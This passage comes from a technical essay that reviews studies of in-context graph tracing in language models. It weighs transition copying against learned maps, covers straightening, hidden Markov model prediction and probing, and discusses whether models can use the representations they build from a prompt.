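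The researchers also tried to test for copying directly, using an ordinary 6×6 grid with one word per node and contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. No run of four words from the test walk appeared in the context, except in a "repeat" condition, where the whole test walk appeared once near the beginning. This repetition barely changed the neighbours' logits (*d* = 0.10). They conclude that the model does not rely solely on copying and is "querying a learned representation of the graph structure".

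That conclusion is stronger than this control supports. The 6×6 grid has 120 directed transitions, and a walk of 1,024 words crosses each about 8.5 times. One repeat raises the count for the tested moves to about 9.5, which would hardly affect a model that averages over all earlier transitions. The control does provide evidence against a model that needs to find the whole sequence in its context.

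On the latent grid, a repeat also had no measurable effect (*d* = 0.0). This result is more informative, because one extra appearance is a large increase for a pair that otherwise appears fewer than three times. But if the score combines all the neighbours, copying could shift probability from one valid successor to another without changing the score much.

### Straighter paths through the activations

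Hosseini and colleagues were mainly interested in a geometric measure called straightening. Write *x*ₖ for the residual stream vector at the *k*-th word in some layer, and *v*ₖ = *x*ₖ₊₁ − *x*ₖ for the step from one word to the next. The curvature is the angle between successive steps:

*c*ₖ = arccos( *v*ₖ · *v*ₖ₊₁ / (‖*v*ₖ‖ ‖*v*ₖ₊₁‖) )

An angle of 0° means the path continues in a straight line, and 180° means it turns back on itself. Straightening is the average curvature in the first layer minus the average in a later one, so a positive value means the path has become straighter. On ordinary text, straightening peaks in the middle layers. It is much weaker when the words are in random order. The hypothesis behind the measure is that a straight path makes the next token easier to predict, because the model can extend the line.

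On the latent grid, a long context increased straightening in layers 15 to 25, with an effect size of *d* = 1.16, or 0.6 for walks through withheld pairs. On the 6×6 grid, average straightening at five context lengths correlated at 0.99 with the neighbours' logits. Two quantities that both rise with context can easily correlate this strongly across only five points. The researchers did not intervene on the geometry, so the evidence linking it to prediction is only correlational.

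Straightening also doesn't show that the activations form a map, because a random walk on a perfect map would not be straight. At an inner node, the walk continues straight a quarter of the time, turns by 90° half the time and reverses a quarter of the time, so the average turn is 90°.

Copying could straighten the path as well. Suppose the word vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another. Any three of them form an equilateral triangle, so the path turns by 120° at every word. Now let each activation also contain a share *a* of the preceding word's vector, as a previous-token head might provide. If no word repeats, the angle satisfies

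cos *c* = −(1 − *a*)² / (1 + *a*² + (1 − *a*)²)

With *a* = ½, the angle falls from 120° to about 100°. The formula is the same if the activation contains a share of the following word's vector instead. A model that copied likely successors into its activations would therefore straighten the path as its predictions improved, although the effect would be smaller when it had to split the copy among several candidates. Such copying would explain why straightening increases with context and with the neighbours' logits, without requiring a map or any hidden nodes.

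### Inferring a hidden node or copying from a similar word

Suppose the withheld words did gain on the non-neighbours. The model might have inferred the hidden nodes, or it might have copied from a similar word. A small example shows how alike these can be. Four hidden nodes lie in a line, and each produces one of two unrelated words:

{lamp, river} – {salt, wolf} – {coin, leaf} – {brick, tune}

The experimenter removes every move from "lamp" to "salt". The rest of the walk contains these moves out of four of the words:

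| Current word | to salt | to wolf | to brick | to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| coin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| leaf | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The walk has now returned to "lamp". "Salt" is a valid next word, and "brick" is not.

Exact copying uses only the first row, so it gives "wolf" a probability of 1 and "salt" a probability of 0. Smoothing the counts wouldn't distinguish "salt" from "brick", because it would raise both equally.

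A model that has inferred the nodes treats "lamp" and "river" as words from the same node. That node always leads to the node of "salt" and "wolf", which produces each word half the time, so the model gives "salt" a probability of 50%.

Similarity copying averages the rows of the table without using nodes, and gives more weight to rows that resemble the row for "lamp". If the weight is the cosine between the rows, "lamp" itself gets 1, "river" gets 0.71, and "coin" and "leaf" get 0.5 each. The words "salt", "wolf", "brick" and "tune" get no weight because they share no successors with "lamp".

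| Method | salt | wolf | brick | tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Inferring the node | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity copying | 22% | 59% | 9% | 9% |

Both of the last two methods put "salt" well ahead of "brick", although "salt" has never followed "lamp".

Similarity copying is much older than transformers. *Similarity-Based Estimation of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, from the 1990s, estimated the probability of unseen word pairs in *Wall Street Journal* text by averaging over words similar to the first word of the pair. This reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 20% on unseen pairs compared with a standard method. The rival approach at the time sorted words into classes and averaged within each class, which is close to inferring a hidden node. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* points out that similarity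 copying can use the same counts both to judge which words are alike and to make the prediction, as in the example.

The latent-grid experiment doesn't distinguish between these two methods, since either would favour neighbours over non-neighbours. Because the words on each node have related meanings, the model doesn't have to learn from the walk which words belong together. If it treats all animals alike and all foods alike, it has only 48 moves between categories to learn, and each appears about 43 times in the long context.

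Putting unrelated words on each node would remove this shortcut. A pool like the 250 nouns from 18 fields of meaning that Kapl and colleagues used for their ordinary grids could supply the words. The model would then have to work out from the context which words share a node. Neighbour mixing would help a little. In the toy model with random vectors, one round of mixing gives two words on the same inner node a cosine of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for words on diagonally adjacent inner nodes. That difference is small, so success with related words doesn't tell us how the model would do with unrelated ones.

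The wrong answers could also be informative, because similarity copying gives 18% to "brick" and "tune", which are three steps from "lamp". Hosseini and colleagues grouped all non-neighbours together, but their logits should show whether words three steps away gained more than the others. A larger gain would suggest similarity copying. The lack of one would be harder to interpret, because a model that copied only from the most similar word, "river", would not produce it either.

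A stricter version of the example would also remove the moves from "river" to "wolf", so that "lamp" leads only to "wolf" and "river" only to "salt". "Lamp" and "river" would then have no successor in common, and the calculation would give "salt" 12.5%, the same as "brick" and "tune". A model that had grouped the words correctly would still give "salt" 50%.

Similarity copying could still work with a second round of matching. "Salt" and "wolf" both follow "coin" and "leaf", so the model could treat them as similar and count a move to one as evidence for the other. With enough rounds, it would in effect have sorted the words into nodes. The two explanations would then make the same predictions, and only evidence from inside the model could distinguish them.

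### Hidden Markov models in pretrained language models

The latent grid is a simple hidden Markov model because each word belongs to only one node. A language model that has learned the groups can therefore identify the walk's position from the current word. In most hidden Markov models, several states can produce the same symbol, so the language model has to combine evidence from several symbols to infer the state.

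For example, suppose a process has two hidden states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. State 1 produces A 75% of the time and B 25%, and state 2 does the reverse. The sequence so far is A A A B. Even with unlimited data, counting transitions gives A only a 40% chance of coming next, because B usually comes from state 2. Applying Bayes' rule to all four symbols gives a 63% chance that the process is in state 1, and a 55% chance of A.

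Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested how close language models come to the best prediction. They gave Qwen and Llama models 4,096 sequences from each of 234 hidden Markov models with 2 to 64 states and symbols, using contexts of 4 to 2,048 symbols. They compared the results with those of the Viterbi algorithm, which uses the true probabilities to find the most likely path through the hidden states. They counted a language model as having converged when its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of Viterbi's and at least 95% of it.

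The language models converged in most settings, and did so reliably when the process was fairly predictable and mixed fast, meaning that its hidden state soon became independent of earlier states. They converged very slowly or not at all when mixing was slow or when the transitions or symbols were close to random. In one slow-mixing setting with 16 states, a gap remained after 2,048 symbols. Viterbi also did badly or needed long contexts in such cases.

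Viterbi isn't quite the best possible predictor, because it uses only the most likely path. In the two-state example, it would pick state 1 and give A a probability of 70% instead of the correct 55%. Matching its accuracy is still a demanding test for a language model, which isn't given the true probabilities that Viterbi uses.

The researchers also compared Qwen2.5-7B with methods that learn from the context alone:

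- **n-gram counting** predicts from the last few symbols. The bigram version, which is ordinary transition counting, did best, because longer n-grams had too few examples of each combination.
- **Baum–Welch** repeatedly re-estimates the hidden transition and symbol probabilities. It knew the correct number of states but converged slowly and often unreliably.
- **Spectral learning** uses the frequencies of pairs and triples of symbols to build a rule for updating an estimate of the hidden state. It approached the optimum, but only with long contexts.

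Qwen did better than all of these and two small neural networks trained on the same sequences. This is evidence that transition counting alone doesn't fully explain Qwen's predictions, but it doesn't identify what Qwen does instead. Dai and colleagues conjecture that Qwen's method resembles spectral learning, because both improve with more context and do worse with slow mixing and high randomness. But almost any method of learning from the sequence would also do worse under those conditions.

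Near-optimal accuracy doesn't imply that a model tracks the hidden state, either. When mixing was fast, a predictor that knew the true probabilities but used only the current symbol was almost as accurate as Viterbi.

### Looking for the algorithm in the activations

A year later, in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai and colleagues looked inside a model to see which algorithm it uses. They replaced Viterbi with the exact Bayesian calculation and compared the language models with the other algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, each with four states. They ruled out Baum–Welch because it did well in short contexts, whereas the language models improved gradually, so the remaining candidates were spectral learning and two kinds of n-gram.

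The linear n-gram matters most here. Each of the last *n* symbols adds a score to every possible next symbol, and the method learns these scores from the context. With four symbols and *n* = 4, it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 scores to learn, whereas a table of every four-symbol window would need 256 rows of four probabilities each. The linear n-gram can therefore predict what follows a window it has never seen, although it has no hidden states. The researchers call the two n-gram methods "soft n-grams".

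They studied Qwen-3-1.7B with linear probes and activation patching. For each candidate algorithm, they trained a probe to read the algorithm's current estimate from the leading principal components of the activations. They then replaced activations with those from another sequence, or changed them just enough for the probe to read the other sequence's estimate, and checked whether the model's top prediction changed accordingly. They compared two kinds of process:

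| Finding | Slow mixing, noisy symbols | Fast mixing, clear symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the bigram estimate? | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of patching the bigram estimate | Almost none | Nearly as large as for the exact Bayesian estimate |
| Effect of patching the linear n-gram estimate | Clearly larger than for bigram or spectral | Large |

The bigram estimate is present in both cases, but it influences the output only when bigrams are enough for good predictions. On the noisy process, Qwen's predictions matched the linear n-gram's by the 64th symbol, while the bigram and spectral predictions still differed from Qwen's after 4,096. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations based on a limited window of recent symbols rather than optimal inference.

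This would put the models between the two accounts. They do more than recall what followed the current symbol, but they don't estimate the hidden process and update a belief about its state. A limited window can be enough when mixing is fast, because older symbols soon stop mattering. In the two-state example, the four symbols in the window contain all the available evidence.

The patching is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it may seem. The linear n-gram's "estimate" is a set of scores for the next symbol. If Qwen's predictions already resemble those scores, a probe for them may only be detecting Qwen's prediction, and a patch in a late layer would overwrite that prediction however Qwen had computed it. Patching the exact Bayesian estimate also steered the output. The evidence would be stronger if an experimenter could change the 64 learned scores inside the model and correctly predict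 the model's response to many different windows.

The evidence for tracking a hidden state is more direct when a model has been trained on the process. Jerpelea (2026, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*) trained a small transformer on text with a hidden variable that moved around a ring of eight states. A linear probe identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that also had access to the model that wrote the text. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring, but Jerpelea noticed that traces of the preceding state, always a neighbour, could produce it. When the analysis used only text from before the first change of state, the ring disappeared from the first two principal components, but a search of the other components still ranked the true order of the states first among all 2,520 possible orders. Ordinary graph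 tracing doesn't allow this check, because the walk moves to a new node at every word.

Dai and colleagues also found that a probe could read the Bayesian estimate of the hidden state from OLMo-2-1B, even though the model predicted these sequences poorly. Even replacing the whole residual stream vector with one from another sequence did not produce the predictions implied by the other sequence's estimate. A late patch carries over the model's own prediction for the other sequence, so OLMo's predictions must have disagreed with the estimate that the probe could read.

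## Asking models to use the graph for another task

OLMo's activations contained an estimate of the hidden state, but its predictions did not follow that estimate. In an ACL 2026 paper, Lepori and colleagues looked for a similar gap in graph tracing. They gave models a walk, checked that the activations had come to resemble the graph, and then, later in the prompt, gave the models a task that required the graph.

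They call a representation inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it in a given context, and deployable if it plays a causal part in the model's response. A flexibly deployable representation also works in contexts other than the one that produced it. The same representation can therefore be deployable for one prompt and inert for another. For example, a model might use its representation of "apple" to continue a walk, but not to answer a question about the grid.

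Lepori and colleagues used the same models and graphs as in their replication of graph tracing. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion), and the graphs were grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, the prompts contained random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk.

### The next word after an interruption

In the first experiment, the model still had to predict the next word, but the walk appeared in one of two places. In one version, the user asked the model to continue a sequence of words, and the experimenters wrote the walk into the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue from the last word. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to output an answer marker before the next word, so a few tokens came between the end of the walk and the prediction.

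For each model and graph, Lepori and colleagues used the context length at which the activations matched the graph best, which ranged from 100 to 1,600. They tested 1,000 random arrangements of the words. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when the walk was in their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message. Extending the context to 1,500 didn't eliminate this difference. The activations matched the graph about equally well in both versions.

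The similar activations are unsurprising. A transformer computes each word's activation only from that word and the text before it, so nothing after the walk can change how the model represents the walk. The two versions differ only in the instructions before the walk.

Exact copying easily explains the drop in accuracy. If the walk ends at "apple" and the prediction follows immediately, an induction head can build its query from "apple" and retrieve the words that followed it earlier. After the interruption, the current token is the answer marker. The marker appears earlier only in the instructions, followed by a comma, so copying what came next doesn't help. The model has to either retrieve "apple" and then look up its successors, or retrieve a prediction it had already made at "apple".

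However, a model with a map would face the same difficulty, because it also has to find where the walk stopped before it can read off the neighbours. This experiment therefore shows that the models struggle to use their information about neighbours after an interruption, but it does not show what form that information takes.

### Two steps down the grid

The second task, adaptive world modelling, asks for something other than the next word. The prompt contains a walk, then examples that pair words according to a rule about their positions, and finally a new word to pair. Suppose the walk comes from this grid:

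| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | egg | sun | box |
| plane | apple | milk | math |
| rock | house | code | phone |
| opera | mango | sand | bird |

If the rule is "two steps down", the examples might pair "car" with "rock", "egg" with "house", "sun" with "code", "box" with "phone", "plane" with "opera" and "milk" with "sand". For the new word "apple", the answer is then "mango", which never directly follows "apple" in the walk. Only the examples show which way is down, because the walk would look the same if the grid were upside down or on its side.

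Lepori and colleagues also tested a rule of one step down and, on the 5×5 grid, a rule of two steps down and one across. Most prompts had ten examples, but prompts for the two-step rule on the 4×4 grid had six, because only eight words on that grid have another word two places below them.

All four models performed poorly. On the 4×4 grid, where they did comparatively well, they scored about 40% on both the one-step and two-step rules.

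Guessing would do about as well. Lepori and colleagues calculate that for the one-step rule, choosing at random among the new word's neighbours in the walk would be right 33.3% of the time, averaged over the words on the 4×4 grid that have a word below them. A model can also use the examples to eliminate wrong answers. Under the one-step rule, it can rule out words that the examples have already given as answers. Under the two-step rule, it can rule out every word in the examples, because no word on a 4×4 grid is both the start of one such move and the end of another. In the example above, this leaves only "mango", "math" and "bird".

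The table gives the expected accuracy of these strategies on the 4×4 grid, assuming the walk has shown every transition. All the figures except the 33% baseline are calculated from the task's design.

| How the model guesses | One-step rule | Two-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any word the right number of steps away | 33% | 25% |
| Any word the examples haven't ruled out | 18% | 33% |
| Any word that meets both conditions | 59% | 80% |

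None of these strategies requires a map. A model can find words two steps from "apple" by chaining two recalled transitions, such as "apple house" and "house mango". An ordinary induction circuit doesn't do this, but it still requires only a list of transitions. The models' 40% is only slightly better than the simplest guesses, and far below what they could have reached by combining recalled transitions with elimination.

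The models did much better when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word before the examples. Some then scored above 75% on the 4×4 grid for both rules, so an inability to learn rules from examples can't fully explain their failure without coordinates. But coordinates also let the model solve the task without an internal representation of the grid, because it can add two to the row number and look for the word with the resulting coordinates.

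### Why the grid fades in the examples

Lepori and colleagues also compared each word's activations in the walk with its activations in the examples. The activations in the examples matched the graph less well, which the researchers took as a sign that the models weren't using the representation flexibly.

Neighbour mixing, the mechanism Arditi proposes for the grid, would produce this difference. In the examples, the token before "apple" belongs to a label such as "Input:", so a previous-token head has no graph neighbour to add. Other heads could still bring in information from earlier occurrences of "apple", which may be why some structure remains.

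The models might have failed to connect the examples with the walk. To test this, Lepori and colleagues put three rounds of the task in one prompt. Each round had a 500-word walk on the same 5×5 grid, with every word in the same place, and three examples of the same rule. Accuracy was still poor. But three rounds on one grid amount to little more than a longer version of the standard prompt, with 1,500 words of walk and nine examples. The prompt did not include the same task on a different arrangement of words.

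### Reasoning models from 2025

Lepori and colleagues gave the task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, all released in 2025. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so they could list every word's neighbours and reconstruct the grid in writing. The contexts contained 1,500 words or pairs, so a walk on the 4×4 grid made each transition about 31 times.

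Some of these models did much better than the open ones on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt gave the coordinates, both Gemini models reached near-perfect accuracy, so they could follow the rule once they had the layout.

In another test, the Gemini models read 1,000 walks and described the structure behind them. They often identified it correctly, but a description counted as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put every word in the wrong place. A model that recognises a square grid can get the size right by counting the 16 or 25 different words. The models did not reach perfect accuracy on the rules even when they were told the grid's size and that the examples map one position to another.

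Most of the reasoning models were good at predicting the next word in a walk, especially on grids, but they usually couldn't apply a rule about positions on the grid. Transition copying predicts this combination. However, these models can also search the prompt explicitly while they reason, so their answers are weaker evidence about the representations that form while they read the walk.

It is also unclear whether written reasoning helps. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often reduced its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes improved considerably when it wrote no reasoning at all. Lepori and colleagues suggest that Flash may then rely on its internal representations instead of faulty written steps, but they describe this as speculation.

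### Demonstrations from other worlds

Several complete rounds of the task do help when each uses a new arrangement of words. Kohsei Matsutani and colleagues report this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, the September 2026 study whose probes and ablation method were described earlier.

They call each arrangement of words on a graph a "world". A demonstration, or shot, contains a walk in one world, examples of the rule, and a new word with its correct answer. The model then gets a walk and examples from another world and has to supply the answer. "Zero-shot" means that no demonstrations come first, although the final question still includes its own examples of the rule. Lepori and colleagues tested roughly this condition.

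Matsutani and colleagues used five kinds of graph:

- a 4×4 grid
- a 5×5 grid
- a 3×5 grid
- a 4×4 triangular grid
- a 4×4 torus

The words were names of fruits, and the rule was two steps to the right. The walks had only 48 to 80 words. The researchers left out questions where the answer appeared two positions before or after the new word in the walk, because a model could copy those answers directly.

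They tested three Qwen3 base models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 300 questions per graph. All three did better with demonstrations than without on all five graphs, and the gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations approached 32. Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-12B and Ministral-3-8B gave similar results.

Demonstrations also helped when they came from a different kind of graph than the one being tested. For instance, a model could improve on a torus after seeing only grids. So the demonstrations probably teach the model something about how to do the task, not only what shape to expect.

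### How much of the gain is elimination?

The demonstrations could teach the model to choose a word that the examples haven't used. On the 4×4 grid, a model that guesses among all sixteen words is right 6.25% of the time. If it learns to guess among the three unused words, its accuracy rises to 33.3%, even if it ignores the walk.

Matsutani and colleagues checked this by shuffling the words of the final walk, which destroys its transitions. The Qwen3 models still did nearly as well, which suggests that elimination accounts for much of their improvement, as the researchers acknowledge.

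Elimination explains only part of the result. When a model chose one of the three remaining words, it was right more than a third of the time, and more often with demonstrations than without. The improvement was modest for Llama-3.2-3B and larger for bigger models.

Some of this could reflect coarse information about position. On the 4×4 grid, every answer to the two-step rule is in the same half of the grid, so an answer's neighbours are often answers too. If neighbour mixing makes nearby words alike, a model could use the graph without counting steps on it, by favouring words that resemble earlier answers. Choosing at random between the two remaining words in the correct half would be right 50% of the time.

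The evidence is clearer for three newer closed models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. Shuffling the final walk clearly reduced their accuracy, so they were using its word order. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations. The researchers requested a single word without explanation, limited responses to 16 tokens, and turned reasoning off or set it to low.

These models can therefore do much better than the open models did in the earlier study. However, chaining two transitions and eliminating used words would score about 80% on a 4×4 grid after a complete walk, and somewhat less here because walks of 48 to 80 words miss some transitions. The result therefore doesn't show that the models use a map. Shuffling would also disrupt this strategy, so the shuffled control can't distinguish it from using a map.

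The experiment also does not show how newer models would do with extended reasoning, which GPT-5 had. To find out, one would have to repeat the original test on the same long walks.

### Does the model use the graph it represents?

The demonstrations changed accuracy but didn't make the graph easier to decode. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, probes for neighbouring words had an average AUROC of 0.78 with no demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random pair of neighbours higher than a random pair of non-neighbours, so random guessing would give 0.5.

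However, the probes did not transfer well. In the last layer, a probe trained on prompts without demonstrations had an AUROC of 0.66 on prompts with 16 demonstrations, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on such prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the two-dimensional subspaces that the probes used was 0.19 between 0 and 16 demonstrations and 0.88 between 16 and 32. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations move the representation to a subspace from which the model can use it more easily.

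The movement and the gain in accuracy happen together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. To test whether the model uses the graph, the researchers used their 20-round method to remove the graph directions from the words of the final walk, then compared the harm with that from the size-matched random control. The table shows how much the log probability of the correct answer fell on the 4×4 grid. A fall of 0.1 means the probability is about 10% lower.

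| Model | No demonstrations: graph removed | No demonstrations: random removal | 16 demonstrations: graph removed | 16 demonstrations: random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Removing the graph from Qwen3-4B did less harm than removing random directions when there were no demonstrations, but about twice as much when there were 16. The researchers tested for this shift in each of the three models on each of the five graphs. It was in the predicted direction in all 15 cases and statistically significant in 12.

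But most of the change comes from the control. In Qwen3-4B, removing the graph did slightly less harm with demonstrations than without, while the harm from random removal fell by three-quarters. Random removal did less harm with demonstrations in all 15 cases, whereas removing the graph did more harm in only eight. With demonstrations, the model may depend on the graph about as much as before but be less sensitive to disturbances in the walk generally, perhaps because it relies more on elimination.

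With 16 demonstrations, removing the graph did more harm than the control in nine of the 15 cases. This supports the idea that the models make some use of these directions, but the effects are small. The removal was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still had an AUROC of about 0.70 without demonstrations and 0.68 with them, so the model might have relied on the remaining graph information.

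As with jackransome's ablation, removing these directions could also disrupt copying, and so interfere with chaining transitions as well as with reading a map.

Two other measurements suggest that demonstrations connect the examples with the walk. With more demonstrations, the activations of the words in the examples matched the graph better, and the final position attended more to the walk relative to the examples, especially in the middle and later layers. The connection seems to be weak without demonstrations, which fits the fading that Lepori and colleagues observed.

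### Why the two studies are compatible

The titles of the two papers seem to contradict each other, but the experiments mostly test different conditions:

| | Lepori and colleagues | Matsutani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds in the prompt | None, or three on the same grid with the same words in place | Up to 32, each with a new arrangement |
| Length of each walk | 100 to 1,600 words in most tests | 48 to 80 words |
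| Open models | Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | Mainly Qwen3 base models |
| Words | Unrelated | Fruits |

The results agree where the conditions overlap, since both studies found poor performance without demonstrations even though the graph was decodable. In the first study, models given only a single walk and a few examples often didn't use the graph. The second shows that including other worlds in the prompt can improve their answers, and part of the improvement may come from using the graph. Lepori and colleagues define inertness relative to a context, so by their definition a representation can be inert without demonstrations and deployable with them.

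They do disagree about how general the limitation is. Lepori and colleagues conclude that representations learned in context are largely inert, and suggest that new training methods or architectures may be needed before models can use them flexibly. The later results show that a different prompt can help without any change to the model. But elimination explains much of the gain in the small models, so these results are weaker evidence against inertness than the rise in accuracy suggests.

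Models can use some structures that they build from a prompt. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026), models inferred concepts from descriptions after a few demonstrations. They formed a shared subspace in the middle and late layers, and interventions showed that its internal structure affected their answers. Those concepts were presumably familiar from training, whereas the positions of "apple" and "house" on a grid are new.

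### What failure on these tasks implies

We would expect a model that only copies transitions to fail on the two-step rule, since "mango" never follows "apple". A model with a map and full access to it should succeed, provided it understands the examples. So the failures are evidence against the idea that graph tracing gives a model a map it can use freely.

Poor results on these tasks don't show that a model has no map. The models also did badly on tasks where recalled transitions alone would have been enough. The interrupted next-word task required only the successors of the last word. On the one-step rule, combining a word's neighbours with elimination would have scored 59%, but the open models scored about 40%. These models reliably continued an uninterrupted walk, so they must have had information about neighbours. Since they failed to use that information on other tasks, they could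 also have failed to use a map.

One possible reason is that the model computes a word's position in the graph too late in its layers. When a later token attends to an earlier word, a head in layer 10 can read only what the first nine layers have computed for that word. In the ring of fruits and vegetables, Park and colleagues found the words' usual relations in layer 6 of Llama and the graph by layer 26. If the same is true here, the early layers that process the examples can use the fact that "apple" is a fruit, but not its position on the grid. Once the position is available, few layers may remain to work out the rule and apply it. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the new meanings available to earlier layers might help. Written reasoning could also get around the problem, because every word the model writes goes back in at the first layer.

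Success can be ambiguous too, since chaining and elimination can score so highly. A 5×5 torus would make a better test. Each word on it has four words exactly two steps away in a straight line, one in each direction. Only one two-step route leads to each of the four, so chaining transitions gives no reason to prefer any of them. To prevent elimination, the experimenter could choose examples of "two steps down" that include none of the four. (A 4×4 torus wouldn't work, because two steps down and two steps up lead to the same word.) If a model consistently preferred the word two steps down to the other three, it would have to know how directions in one part of the graph correspond to directions in another, which a list of transitions doesn't directly provide.
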